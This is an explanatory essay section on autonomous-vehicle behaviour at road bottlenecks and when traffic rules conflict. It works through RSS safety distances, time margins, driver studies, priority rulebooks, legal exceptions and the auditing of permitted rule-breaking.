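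People make this judgement as they drive. Youssef, Waterson and Plant (2025), in *That's a bit of a tight squeeze!*, recorded nine drivers in Southampton who thought aloud as they drove their own cars along a 7.3-mile route. The drivers had 175 encounters at narrow places, and in 24% of them both vehicles went through at once, typically because the driver on the clear side pulled in slightly. An AV whose map marked these stretches as "one vehicle at a time" would have waited unnecessarily in many of those cases.

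*Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (2024) assumes that each vehicle already has the bottleneck's location and approximate size. This is reasonable for roadworks but less so for parked cars, which come and go. The AV may also detect only the first two cars in a row of six, and without the full length of the narrow section it can't calculate how long it will take to get through.

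The AV also has to find a place to wait. *Scene Modeling of Autonomous Vehicles Avoiding Stationary and Moving Vehicles* (2024) describes software that outlines the free space on a narrow road, lists the gaps between vehicles where the AV could pull over, and selects the best one. These gaps are often small and irregularly placed. A gap that is good for the AV may be awkward for the van, for instance if the AV's rear corner sticks out, so the software has to check the van's path as well as the AV's.

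### The safe part

A designer can check whether the two vehicles might collide and, as a separate check, whether the AV is being considerate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a method for the collision check called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which develops self-driving technology, and wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas that a computer can verify.

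RSS starts from five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind; don't cut in recklessly; right of way is given, not taken; be careful where you can't see far; and if you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must. No driver can guard against everything other people might do, so RSS limits what each driver has to assume, such as how hard another car might accelerate. It derives minimum distances from these limits. When two cars come closer than the minimum, both must respond in a specified way.

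For two cars meeting head-on, the minimum distance is the total distance they would cover if both sped up for a moment before reacting and then braked to a stop:

*d* = *ρ*(*v*₁ + *u*₁)/2 + *u*₁²/(2*b*₁) + *ρ*(*v*₂ + *u*₂)/2 + *u*₂²/(2*b*₂)

The symbols, slightly simplified from the original, are:

- *v*₁: the speed of the car that is in its correct lane. Here this is the van.
- *v*₂: the speed of the car in the wrong lane for its direction. Here this is the AV, because it has pulled out around the parked cars.
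- *ρ*: the response time, before either car starts to brake.
- *a*: the most that either car accelerates during the response time.
- *u*₁ and *u*₂: the speeds the cars have reached by the end of it, so *u*₁ = *v*₁ + *aρ* and *u*₂ = *v*₂ + *aρ*.
- *b*₁ and *b*₂: how hard each car brakes, at the least. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the car in the wrong lane should brake harder, so *b*₂ is larger than *b*₁.

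They gave no values for the response time, acceleration or braking, and argued that regulators should set them. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 8 m/s (about 18 mph), with *ρ* = 1 second, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*₁ = 3 m/s² and *b*₂ = 4 m/s². Each could speed up to 10 m/s before braking. The van would travel 9 metres during the response time and 16.7 metres while braking, and the AV would travel 9 metres and 12.5 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore about 47 metres. Cutting the response time to half a second would reduce it to about 32 metres.

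Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if all cars respond as RSS requires, they won't collide. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to verify this for movement along the road. Both proofs depend on their assumptions, so the guarantee no longer holds if the van's driver takes two seconds to react.

Suppose the AV is at the entrance to a narrow section 40 metres long, and the van is 60 metres from the other end. They are 100 metres apart, more than twice the minimum safe distance, but closing at 16 m/s. If the AV enters, after 3.3 seconds they will be 47 metres apart, with the AV still alongside the parked cars. Under RSS, both would then have to brake to a stop. The AV wouldn't hit the van, but it would leave the van no room to pass.

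To avoid this, a planner could require the minimum distance until the AV is back on its own side. At the start, the van would then have to be about 97 metres from its end instead of 60, and it would arrive 6.5 seconds after the AV had left. Driving more slowly hardly helps, because the vehicles need less distance but take longer to cover it. At 4 m/s the AV would still need 6.4 seconds.

A designer could instead check the distance only when the AV enters the oncoming lane, and rely on the AV to leave it in time. This is closer to what human drivers do, but it gives up the RSS guarantee during the last part of the pass. If the AV stalled then, it would depend on the van's driver to brake promptly. The rest of the example uses this weaker check because, under the full one, the AV would already have to wait whenever the margin was below 6.5 seconds, and a rule about consideration would add little.

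### Can an AV be too careful?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider one reading of the duty of care, that "our actions should not affect other road users", valid but not useful. Under this reading, an AV would change lanes only if everyone else could carry on exactly as before. They argue that this would be over-cautious in most societies and that the AV would block traffic.

This seems right for a lane change in heavy traffic, where drivers expect to adjust to each other. It is less convincing for passing parked cars, where the Code asks the driver on the blocked side to give way. But an AV that is never allowed to make the other driver ease off even slightly could wait a very long time, so a designer has to allow some effect on others and decide how much.

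*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) examines what the RSS rules require of a car. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Temporal logic can express that a car always stays in its lane, but not that it ought to, or what it should do if it leaves the lane.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's analysis of "right of way is given, not taken" applies directly to a street with cars parked on both sides. If the rule only forbids taking priority, two careful AVs could face each other forever without breaking it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a duty to give priority to someone, which they assign to the group because no single car can carry it out. This rules out the stand-off in theory, but the two AVs still need a way to decide which goes first.

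The prohibition was also hard to word. In their first version, each car had to ensure that it didn't proceed unless everyone else had given way. But if a car skids on a wet road and can't help proceeding, this rule implies that it must make everyone else give way, which it can't do. They fixed this by treating priority as something the group grants, and forbidding a car to proceed unless the group has granted it priority.

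They turned the passage about over-caution into a further rule, that a car changing lanes shouldn't insist on a perfect gap. They concluded that RSS sometimes requires an AV to force its way in. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), a later paper on the same rules, describes RSS as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving, and notes that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. By setting the braking values, a regulator partly decides which driving counts as aggressive.

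Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also object that RSS considers the AV's relation to every other car separately. An AV that keeps braking might cause the driver behind to brake too, and a third car to run into the second. The AV has kept its distance from everyone, so under RSS it isn't responsible. They argue that this lets AVs facilitate accidents between other people. In the narrow street, an AV that gives way to the van at the last moment could contribute to a collision between the cars behind it.

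### The considerate part

For consideration, the example uses a time margin. The AV is 5 metres long, so it has to travel 45 metres before its rear bumper is out of the narrow section. At 8 m/s this takes 5.6 seconds. The van covers its 60 metres in 7.5 seconds. In general, for a section of length *L*, an AV of length *l* and speed *v*, and another vehicle at distance *D* and speed *s*, the AV may enter if:

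*D*/*s* − (*L* + *l*)/*v* ≥ *T*

Here the left side is 1.9 seconds, so the AV goes if the designer has set *T* to 1.5 seconds and waits if *T* is 3 seconds. Both settings leave room for oncoming traffic in the sense that the AV is out before the van arrives.

The table shows how the result changes with the other road user's behaviour. In the last row, the AV's behaviour changes instead, and it starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² until it reaches 8 m/s.

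| Situation | AV clears | Other arrives | Margin | *T* = 1.5 s | *T* = 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van keeps to 8 m/s | 5.6 s | 7.5 s | 1.9 s | Go | Wait |
| Van slows to 6 m/s | 5.6 s | 10 s | 4.4 s | Go | Go |
| Van speeds up to 10 m/s | 5.6 s | 6 s | 0.4 s | Wait | Wait |
| Van flashes its lights but keeps to 8 m/s | 5.6 s | 7.5 s | 1.9 s | Go | Wait |
| Cyclist at 5 m/s instead of a van | 5.6 s | 12 s | 6.4 s | Go | Go |
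| Van at 8 m/s, AV starts from rest | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | −0.1 s | Wait | Wait |

If the van slows, the calculation assumes it will stay slow. The driver may be giving way, or may only be slowing for a speed hump before speeding up again. The AV could wait for a second sign that the van is giving way, such as a move towards the kerb, but each second of waiting uses up some of the gap.

**If the van flashes its lights**, the formula doesn't change. Under Rule 110 of the Code, drivers should flash their headlights only to let others know they are there. A cautious designer could have the AV ignore the flash and wait for the van to slow, which increases the margin anyway. But a driver who has flashed and stopped may not understand why the AV is still waiting.

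**If a cyclist is coming**, the margin is generous but the formula fits less well. With a margin of exactly 1.5 seconds, a van would be 12 metres away, but a cyclist would be only 7.5 metres away and might find the car's approach alarming. The designer may want a longer *T* for bicycles, or a minimum distance as well. The AV and the bicycle could perhaps pass side by side, but the Code's 1.5 metres applies to overtaking cyclists, and Rule 163 gives no distance for meeting one head-on.

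Small measurement errors can also change the result. If the van is actually travelling at 8.5 m/s, about 1 mph faster than the AV estimated, the margin falls to 1.4 seconds and an AV with *T* = 1.5 should have waited. An error of slightly more than 3 metres in the van's position has the same effect. The designer can allow for this by adding the likely error to *T*, although a less accurate AV will then wait more often than a more accurate one on the same street.

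### What waiting costs

If the AV waits, a van 5 metres long has to travel 105 metres before the AV can start: 60 to reach the section, 40 to get through it and 5 to clear it. This takes about 13 seconds. If nine more cars follow the van at two-second intervals, the wait rises to about 31 seconds. With a car arriving behind the AV every five seconds, six drivers would be queuing by then. Under Rule 169, drivers should not hold up a long queue, but the rule is mainly about large and slow vehicles and doesn't define "long".

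The wait could be much longer than this. A car entering the far end takes 5.6 seconds to get through. The AV then needs 7.6 seconds from a standing start, plus a 1.5-second margin, so it can go only if the next car is at least 14.7 seconds behind the last one. Even on a road that isn't busy, with about 250 evenly spaced vehicles an hour, the AV would be stuck until somebody let it through. Real traffic comes in bunches, so there would be some longer gaps, but the AV would depend on them.

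*Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* proposes aiming instead for equal flow in both directions when traffic is dense. Drivers on the clear side have priority but can give it up. If ten cars are waiting on each side and they alternate one by one at 8 m/s, all 20 need about 112 seconds to get through, because the section has to empty after every car. If all ten from one side go and then the other ten, at two-second intervals, they need about 47 seconds. Alternating makes most people wait longer, even though it looks more polite. How a planner should weigh one person's delay against another's is a separate problem.

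### How drivers settle who goes first

British drivers in the on-road study by Youssef and colleagues agreed on who should give way when only one side was blocked. But in 32% of those encounters, the oncoming driver went first even though the obstruction was on their side. Some of these drivers had probably arrived well before the other. If the study's nine drivers in one city are representative, an AV on the clear side that expected oncoming drivers to follow Rule 163 would still be wrong about a third of the time.

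When both sides are blocked, the first driver to arrive is usually said to go first. *Interaction at the Bottleneck*, a traffic observation in Germany, found this pattern. But *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario* (Schuler, Quante and colleagues, 2022) found that the driver who arrived second went through first in 60% of 100 filmed encounters in Braunschweig, where wider pavements narrow the road from both sides. A side road just north of the bottleneck may have slowed drivers coming from that direction. *Trajectory-based traffic observation of cooperation at a road narrowing* (2023) also found a place where the direction of travel mattered more than the order of arrival. Local drivers seem to develop their own rules, which an AV from elsewhere wouldn't know.

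Drivers in the Braunschweig video communicated almost entirely through speed and sideways movement. Schuler and colleagues detected a few hand gestures but no other deliberate signals, such as flashed headlights. Among drivers who went second, 41% slowed and moved towards the side of the road, and another 25% did both and then stopped. Among those who went first, 42% changed nothing, but 21% slowed down and then sped up again. Slowing alone is therefore weak evidence that a driver is giving way, and a move towards the kerb is probably more reliable.

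Simulator studies suggest that people read an AV in the same way. In *Communication via motion* (2021), 34 people got through faster and crashed less when the AV moved sideways as well as changing speed. *The Matter of How and When* (Rettenmaier and Bengler, 2021) then tested 31 people at a bottleneck with a double-parked vehicle on each side. To give way, the AV slowed in two steps, and in some runs it also moved one metre towards the edge of the road. To go first, it kept its speed, and in some runs it also moved towards the centre. Some versions also displayed an arrow on the front of the AV.

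No one crashed in the normal encounters in which the AV moved sideways. People found the AV easiest to understand when it combined this movement with a display, and they got through fastest when it used both to give way. A change of speed alone is hard to see in a car coming straight at you, but a sideways move changes your view of the car much more.

Rettenmaier and Bengler also tested an AV that reversed its decision to give way. It began to give way 50 metres from a bottleneck on its own side, then lost track of the oncoming car at 30 metres, switched its display and drove on. All the participants noticed the change, but 48% crashed. In two earlier studies, with only the display or only the movement, the crash rates were 95% and 97%. The simulated AV did not try to avoid the other car after driving on, so a real one would presumably crash less often. Still, these results are a strong reason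 not to let the AV switch from waiting to going whenever its recalculated margin crosses *T*. Once it has visibly given way, it should keep waiting unless the other driver clearly declines to go first.

An AV can also be considerate by signalling early. In about half of the passages that Rettenmaier and Bengler analysed, drivers had already braked before the AV showed what it would do, so they recommend signalling sooner. They also suggest the AV could go first if a driver brakes even before the earlier signal. That would save time, but a fleet of AVs doing it would regularly take advantage of the most cautious drivers.

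Most of this evidence comes from Germany. *Narrow Passage Interactions* (Youssef, Plant and Waterson, 2023) reports a British survey in which 243 drivers rated how likely they were to give way where both sides of the road were blocked. The median answer was "very likely" on a clear, leisurely drive, but "unlikely" for someone in a rush or going uphill. Drivers were also less willing to give way if cars were following them, or if the other vehicle was an AV. These encounters were imagined, but if drivers behave the same way on the road, an AV that waits for others to let it through could wait longer than a person would.

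### Choosing the margin

The simulator results offer one way to choose *T*. Rettenmaier and Bengler found that people took about 1.3 seconds to notice, understand and respond to the AV's signal, and they assumed comfortable braking of 2 m/s². At 8 m/s, a driver covers about 10 metres in 1.3 seconds and needs another 16 to stop. If the AV is out of the section while the van is still 26 metres away, the van's driver can see that the way is clear before having to brake. In time, this is:

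*T* = 1.3 + 8/(2 × 2) = 3.3 seconds

This supports the 3-second version over the 1.5-second one only if the designer has already decided that the van's driver shouldn't have to brake at all. Someone who thinks it reasonable for the driver to slow down slightly could defend a shorter margin.

Another approach is to find out what drivers accept. Miller, Zgonnikov and colleagues, in *Analyzing Driver Decision-Making in Narrow Passages*, had people watch videos of an approaching car and press a key for "drive" or "wait". The car was 4, 6 or 8 seconds away, and each person made 240 decisions. An experiment like this can show when drivers are willing to go, but the oncoming driver might prefer them to wait, so the most common choice isn't necessarily the considerate one.

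### What the rule covers and what it leaves open

Under the finished rule, an AV enters the narrow section only if the vehicles are far enough apart to stop and the AV will be out at least *T* seconds before the other arrives. The rule gives the right answer in three of the four cases set out earlier for this directive, but an AV that brakes at the last moment would still comply. The bottleneck studies suggest the rule should also require the AV to slow early and move towards its own side as soon as it has decided to wait.

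Several choices are still the designer's, because the law, the Code and the research give at most a starting point for each.

| Choice | In the example | Nearest guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Time margin *T* | 1.5 or 3 seconds | No figure in Rule 163; about 3.3 seconds if the other driver should not have to brake |
| Response and braking values | 1 second; 3 and 4 m/s² | Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave them to regulators |
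| When the safe distance must hold | On entry only | At every moment under RSS, which here means a 6.5-second margin |
| Margin for a bicycle | Same as for a van | Rule 153 asks for "room" in traffic-calmed streets |
| Sign that the other driver is giving way | Lower speed | Slowing and moving aside, in the Braunschweig video |
| Longest acceptable wait | No limit | Rule 169 mentions "a long queue" |

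The lack of a limit on how long the AV waits would probably cause problems first. A designer could reduce *T* as the queue grows, or have the AV edge forward to signal that it is waiting to go, as many drivers do. Either change would help the drivers behind the AV but make it less considerate to the next oncoming driver.

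## What the vehicle does when directives conflict or should be broken

An AV that waits behind parked cars, as Rule 163 advises, can hold up a long queue, which Rule 169 advises against. Adding more directives wouldn't solve this, because each new one can conflict with existing ones.

The law settles some conflicts. Dutch traffic regulations rank a police officer's instructions above traffic signs, and signs above the general rules. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, found a similar order implied in the Highway Code, where an officer directing traffic overrides temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. Both orders rank instructions by their source, so they don't settle conflicts between two everyday rules in the same code, which are probably more common.

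In 2017, Henry Prakken distinguished between rule-governed and rule-guided behaviour. A rule-governed AV does whatever the rules require. For a rule-guided AV, the law is one influence among several, and social conventions, the purpose of the journey or common sense can sometimes override it. Prakken thought AVs should be rule-guided, since people build them to get from A to B, not to obey the law. In one of his examples, a driver passes a stationary vehicle where changing lanes is forbidden but nothing is coming. A rule-guided AV still needs a precise account of what the law requires, as well as a way to decide which consideration takes priority when they conflict.

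### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used on the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by Aptiv. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule assigns every possible outcome a violation score, with zero meaning full compliance. An outcome includes what everyone else on the road does, so in practice the planner scores a trajectory together with a prediction of what others will do. The method treats no outcome as infeasible, so if every available trajectory breaks some rule, the AV still has to choose the least bad one.

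Designers can rank some pairs of rules and leave others unranked. The definition that compares two trajectories *x* and *y* allows for this:

*x* is at least as good as *y* if, for every rule on which *x* scores worse than *y*, there is a higher-ranked rule on which *x* scores better.

A trajectory that does worse than another on one rule can still count as at least as good overall, but only if it does better on a more important rule. If the designers have ranked all the rules in a single order, the planner can compare two trajectories rule by rule from the top, and the first rule on which they differ decides between them. If some rules are unranked relative to each other, each trajectory may do worse than the other on some rule without doing better on a more important one. The rulebook then doesn't determine which trajectory is better.

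### A slow cyclist and a solid centre line

Suppose an AV comes up behind a cyclist travelling at 5 m/s (about 11 mph) on a road with a solid centre line that continues for another 600 metres. Nothing is coming the other way. Under Rule 129 of the Highway Code, the AV could cross the line to overtake a cyclist doing 10 mph or less, but this one is slightly too fast. The AV has three options:

- It can stay behind until the line ends, which takes 120 seconds instead of the 50 it would take at 12 m/s.
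- It can cross the line for about 4 seconds and leave the cyclist a gap of 1.5 metres.
- It can squeeze past inside the lane. If the lane is 3.5 metres wide, the cyclist takes up the first 0.8 metres and the AV is 2 metres wide, the gap is 0.7 metres.

| Rule | Violation score | Stay behind | Cross the line | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Speed of any predicted collision (m/s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
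| Clearance | Shortfall from 1.5 metres | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Lane marking | Seconds over the line | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Progress | Seconds of delay | 70 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the designers rank safety first and clearance second, and put lane marking and progress below both without ranking them against each other. All three options tie on safety, and squeezing past is ruled out because it does worse than the other two on clearance. Staying behind does better than crossing does on lane marking but worse on progress. Because those two rules are unranked, the rulebook gives the AV no way to choose between staying behind and crossing.

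Adding one more priority resolves the conflict, and the vehicle's choice depends on which directive the designers rank higher. The last row of the next table shows what happens if they rank clearance last instead.

| Priority order, highest first | What the AV does |
|---|---|
| Safety, clearance, lane marking, progress | Stays behind |
| Safety, clearance, progress, lane marking | Crosses the line |
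| Safety, lane marking, progress, clearance | Squeezes past |

Censi and colleagues consider the gaps in the order an advantage because they leave developers free to settle details that nobody else cares about. But the car has to do something, so developers keep adding priorities until the planner has a complete order. This means that someone at the company will eventually rank any pair of rules left unranked. Censi and colleagues want national or global regulations, rather than engineers, to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after a public debate.

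They also proved that a developer can rank two unranked rules, merge two rules of equal rank, or add a new rule below all the others without reversing any strict preference already in the rulebook. A government could therefore publish a short rulebook and let manufacturers extend it in these ways, but adding a new rule higher up could change earlier choices.

Strict priorities allow no trade-offs. With the first order in the table, the AV would stay behind the cyclist whether the delay was 70 seconds or 70 minutes. With either of the first two orders, it would choose a trajectory that leaves 1.50 metres over one that leaves 1.49, however much better the second was in other respects. Designers can allow a small tolerance, or merge two rules into a weighted sum, but then they have to decide how many seconds of delay justify one second over the line.

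Censi and colleagues tried different rule priorities on the planner of nuTonomy's research car. When passing a stationary vehicle, the car crossed the lane boundary if clearance ranked first, but stayed in its lane and passed too close if lane keeping ranked first. In another test, they fed the planner false input in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, moving slowly towards the car and too close for it to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner chose to swerve and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because this gave the car more distance in which to slow down. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault took priority, it chose to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road, at a higher speed.

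These tests used only a few rules at a time. The production software had about 15, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. They expected to sort these into about a dozen priority groups, with human safety at the top, and considered the rest of the ranking open to discussion.

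### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Ranking an AV's rules implies that it may break a lower rule to follow a higher one. In their 2018 consultation, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission asked whether the law should permit this in two cases, exceeding the speed limit and driving onto the pavement. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) reviewed the published answers.

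The commissions suggested three reasons why a careful driver might mount the pavement, and support for them varied.

| Reason for mounting the pavement | Support among respondents |
|---|---|
| To avoid a collision | A majority, as a last resort |
| To let an emergency vehicle pass | A small majority, at low speed |
| To let other traffic through | About a third |

The third reason applies to the van in the narrow street. A driver who puts two wheels on the pavement makes room for oncoming traffic but takes space from pedestrians. A minority of respondents opposed mounting the pavement for any reason, because children or people with impaired sight or hearing might not be able to get out of the way. British law already excuses a driver who leaves the road to save life, put out a fire or meet a similar emergency, but courts have very rarely ruled on what counts.

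Some respondents would allow no exceptions to the speed limit. They feared that any tolerance would become the new limit, and argued that a driver should never start a manoeuvre that needs excess speed. Others would let an AV speed up briefly to finish overtaking before an oncoming car arrived, or slow gradually when entering a lower limit instead of braking sharply. Some suggested allowing excess speed for at most 5 or 10 seconds. Nobody wanted AVs to go much faster than the limit. The argument about never starting the manoeuvre works well against routine speeding, but it doesn't help an AV that is already alongside a lorry when a car pulls out ahead.

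People disagreed so much about two fairly simple rules that Reed and colleagues concluded nobody could write down every exception in advance. They proposed an "ethical goal function", which scores an AV's possible actions by how well they fit what society values, with safety as the main aim. Machine learning would handle tasks such as recognising objects and keeping in lane, explicit rules would set limits, and the goal function would guide the AV where the rules weren't enough. To decide whether to exceed a speed limit, the AV would work out which speed scored highest, given the risk of collision, the road, the weather and the behaviour of others.

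Under the proposal, an international body would design the framework and each country's government would set the values, after consulting the public and testing the function in simulation. Governments could then revise it as they saw how AVs behaved. Manufacturers could still sell cars with a sporty or comfortable driving style, as long as the cars stayed within the function. Reed and colleagues reject an "ethical knob" that lets passengers choose how far the car favours their own safety, because a selfish setting could kill a pedestrian.

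Reed and colleagues want people to write the function partly because, they argue, software can't learn human values from human behaviour. That argument was more persuasive in 2021 than it is now, when language models can often explain why an exception to a rule would be reasonable. Their democratic argument doesn't depend on it, since people might not want a manufacturer to choose the values even if it could train a car to apply them well. But the proposal is mainly about who should write the function, and they don't supply one. A minister would have to decide, for instance, how much extra risk to pedestrians is acceptable to clear a blocked street, which governments have been able to leave unstated for human drivers.

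It is also unclear when the function should apply. If it applies all the time, every traffic rule becomes subject to trade-offs. If it applies only in emergencies, someone has to define an emergency, which Reed and colleagues acknowledge would be very hard because emergencies are by nature unexpected.

### Exceptions based on the duty of care

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) take a much stricter approach in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. They think American law already contains the exceptions an AV needs, if developers look beyond the traffic code. Every road user owes the others a duty of care, and the defence of necessity can excuse someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that a citizen can't be expected to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".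 For a necessity defence, Florida's jury instructions require that the danger was real and imminent, that the defendant had no reasonable alternative and didn't cause the danger intentionally, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm done.

They turn this into four principles, numbered from zero:

- **Principle 0:** The AV keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
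- **Principle 1:** It may set aside a traffic rule if this is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful movement would avoid it, if the AV predicts greater harm from obeying, and if nobody else's duty of care suffers.
- **Principle 2A:** Otherwise, it obeys every explicit traffic rule.
- **Principle 2B:** Where a rule needs interpretation, it may choose a movement that helps traffic flow, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

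To apply these, the planner uses three nested zones around the AV. When another road user enters the outermost zone, the AV may have to brake or steer uncomfortably. The edge of the middle zone marks the smallest distance that satisfies the duty of care. The innermost zone is the AV's own outline, possibly with a margin for sensor error. Only a predicted breach of the innermost zone counts as an imminent collision and allows the AV to break a rule. Even then, the AV must expect to be driving legally again, or to have reached a safe state, by the end of the planned trajectory.

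D'Amato and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who steps out in front of an AV on a road with a double yellow line, too late for the AV to stop. If the opposite lane is empty, the AV crosses the line. If a car is coming, it stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. The nuTonomy planner also stayed in its lane when it gave priority to avoiding fault, but D'Amato and colleagues have a reason besides avoiding blame. They don't want the AV to draw someone else into the crash.

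The second half of the example depends heavily on the size of the middle zone. The AV must not bring the oncoming car into that zone, even if the two vehicles would miss each other. If the zone is large enough, the AV would hit the pedestrian when it could have swerved and only frightened the other driver. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overcautious zone can rule out ways of avoiding a collision, but they don't specify the zone's size.

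In everyday conflicts, the principles proposed by D'Amato and colleagues nearly always favour the traffic code. The AV would follow the cyclist for the full 600 metres, because a delay is not a collision, and it would not mount the pavement for the van. If the law allowed it to cross into the opposite lane to pass an "obstruction", it could do so to get round a double-parked car, since a developer may reasonably interpret the word to include one. D'Amato and colleagues accept that traffic may move less freely as a result. If a developer thinks a rule obstructs traffic without improving safety, they want the developer to raise it with regulators. Until the regulators act, the AV can't do a favour that involves even a minor breach, such as edging over a solid line to give a cyclist more room when no collision is imminent.

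### Programming the exceptions

Researchers have built several small systems that represent rules and exceptions explicitly. Collenette and colleagues wrote an advisory program called RoTRA, which an AV can consult as it drives. They analysed all 307 rules in the Highway Code, left out those that don't apply to AVs, and wrote the rest as 313 Prolog rules. The AV sends RoTRA its planned actions and its model of its surroundings. In about a millisecond, RoTRA returns a list of actions, each labelled "must" or "should". Each rule is also labelled for standard or emergency driving, so a different set of rules applies in an emergency.

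In one example, an AV has left a foggy area with its fog lights still on. The reply tells it to turn them off, to drive with care and attention, not to drive dangerously and to show consideration for others, and labels all four directives "must". Only the first is an action the car can carry out directly. Collenette and colleagues judged defining consideration to be beyond their scope, but they found a partial substitute for it.

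Collenette and colleagues tested two simulated drivers on a grid of roads, at a traffic light, while overtaking and while turning right. One followed all of RoTRA's advice. The other, called "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" items and otherwise finished as fast as it could. Both obeyed the traffic light. The second driver stayed in the overtaking lane after passing a slower car, and turned right in front of oncoming traffic without leaving it room. The researchers would have failed the second driver on a driving test, although it broke no explicit "must" rule. They suggested that specific "should" rules can stand in for abstract demands such as consideration.

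This supports using directives in place of the abstract norm, but the test was very small and its results were descriptions of behaviour rather than measurements. The test also didn't cover conflicts, since the first driver could follow every piece of advice in all three situations. RoTRA doesn't check whether its recommendations conflict, and leaves that check to the AV.

Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, allow for exceptions within the rules. They write Highway Code rules for junctions in Logical English, which software converts to Prolog. In one version, a vehicle must stop at a stop sign with a solid white line unless "there is an exception for the vehicle". Such rules are called defeasible because they apply unless there is an exception. The programmer can list known exceptions, such as emergency vehicles, and the vehicle can add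 another while driving by stating a justification.

In the example Sartor and Wyner print, any justification is enough to create an exception at the time. A separate program, the validator, then checks whether the AV should be penalised. The AV starts with a stock of points, loses some for each penalty and becomes less likely to break rules as they run out. Sartor and Wyner describe an AV in a hurry that might speed or fail to stop at a junction if it detects nobody it could hit. This seems a poor model of a considerate driver, since an AV with plenty of points would accept the penalties, and the person most at risk is the one it failed to detect. The system is a proof of concept that can run in two traffic simulators, and Sartor and Wyner have not yet measured how well it drives.

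*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a car whose preferences change with the situation. In active inference, a theory originally from neuroscience, an agent chooses the actions it expects to lead to the observations it prefers. The car can stay in its lane or move to the right. It strongly prefers not to hear other drivers honk, and it expects honking if it crosses a solid line, so it normally stays in its lane until the line becomes dashed. A siren strengthens its preference for the right-hand lane so much that it crosses the solid line despite the expected honking.

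Constant and colleagues simulated seven combinations of line and siren, with ten decisions in each, and the car behaved as they intended. The car had only four possible locations, and they had set its preferences by hand to produce this behaviour. They describe the result as a module for one type of situation and suggest that a car could learn its preferences from local driving. The simulation shows that one norm can override another without the programmer deleting either. It doesn't show how a car would choose among dozens of norms, or what it would do if it mistook a burglar alarm for a siren.

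### Checking a broken rule afterwards

All these approaches face the objection that permitted rule-breaking is hard to audit. Anyone with an AV's speed log can tell whether it obeyed a rule never to exceed 30 mph. If the rule allows it to exceed 30 mph when necessary, an auditor also needs to know what the AV detected, what it predicted and which alternatives it had. A manufacturer could describe almost any breach as necessary, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

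D'Amato and colleagues avoid most of the problem by keeping exceptions rare. They add that if AVs follow the traffic code strictly, changing it changes how every AV drives, which gives the public more control over AVs than it has over human drivers. Reed and colleagues point out that AVs record their speed, position and braking continuously, so investigators would have much better evidence than they usually have about a human driver. They argue that a manufacturer could use the published goal function to show that a car had acted as society wanted.

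Sartor and Wyner's validator works somewhat like a court. It receives a report of the violation from a roadside camera and the AV's own account of the scene and its reasoning. The camera can confirm that the AV ran a red light but not that an ambulance was behind it, so the validator relies on the AV for that, and the AV might be mistaken. RoTRA has the same weakness. Collenette and colleagues assume that the car reports truthfully, but they mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a reason to doubt this in practice. An auditor can therefore use a log to check whether the AV reasoned correctly from its beliefs, but needs raw sensor data or another witness to check the beliefs.

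A single claim that a car had to break a rule may be impossible to disprove, but a regulator could compare how often each fleet makes such claims on similar roads. If one company's cars mounted the pavement ten times as often as another's, the regulator would have good reason to examine the raw data. This works only if companies must report every exception, including those in which nobody was hurt.

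### How to rank an advisory rule

Designers also have to decide how to treat advisory rules, which are worded with "should". They could make them weak rules, defaults or tie-breakers, and the choice affects what the AV does.

A tie-breaker goes at the bottom of the order and matters only when two trajectories are equal on everything else. Advice treated this way would rarely matter, because trajectories almost never tie exactly when one of the scores is a delay in seconds. An AV that used the 1.5-metre gap as a tie-breaker would drive much like the "morally bankrupt" car, squeezing past the cyclist whether that saved 65 seconds or one.

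A weak rule ranks below the legal requirements but above progress, so the AV would then stay behind the cyclist, which is better. But the wording of a rule is a poor guide to its importance. If something in the lane ahead, such as a fallen branch, made staying behind unsafe, the AV would have to either cross the line or squeeze past the cyclist. It would squeeze past, because not crossing the line is a "must" and leaving enough of a gap is only a "should". Most people would probably prefer it to cross the line if the road were empty. This conflict between a "must" and a "should" is therefore less straightforward than Collenette and colleagues expected.

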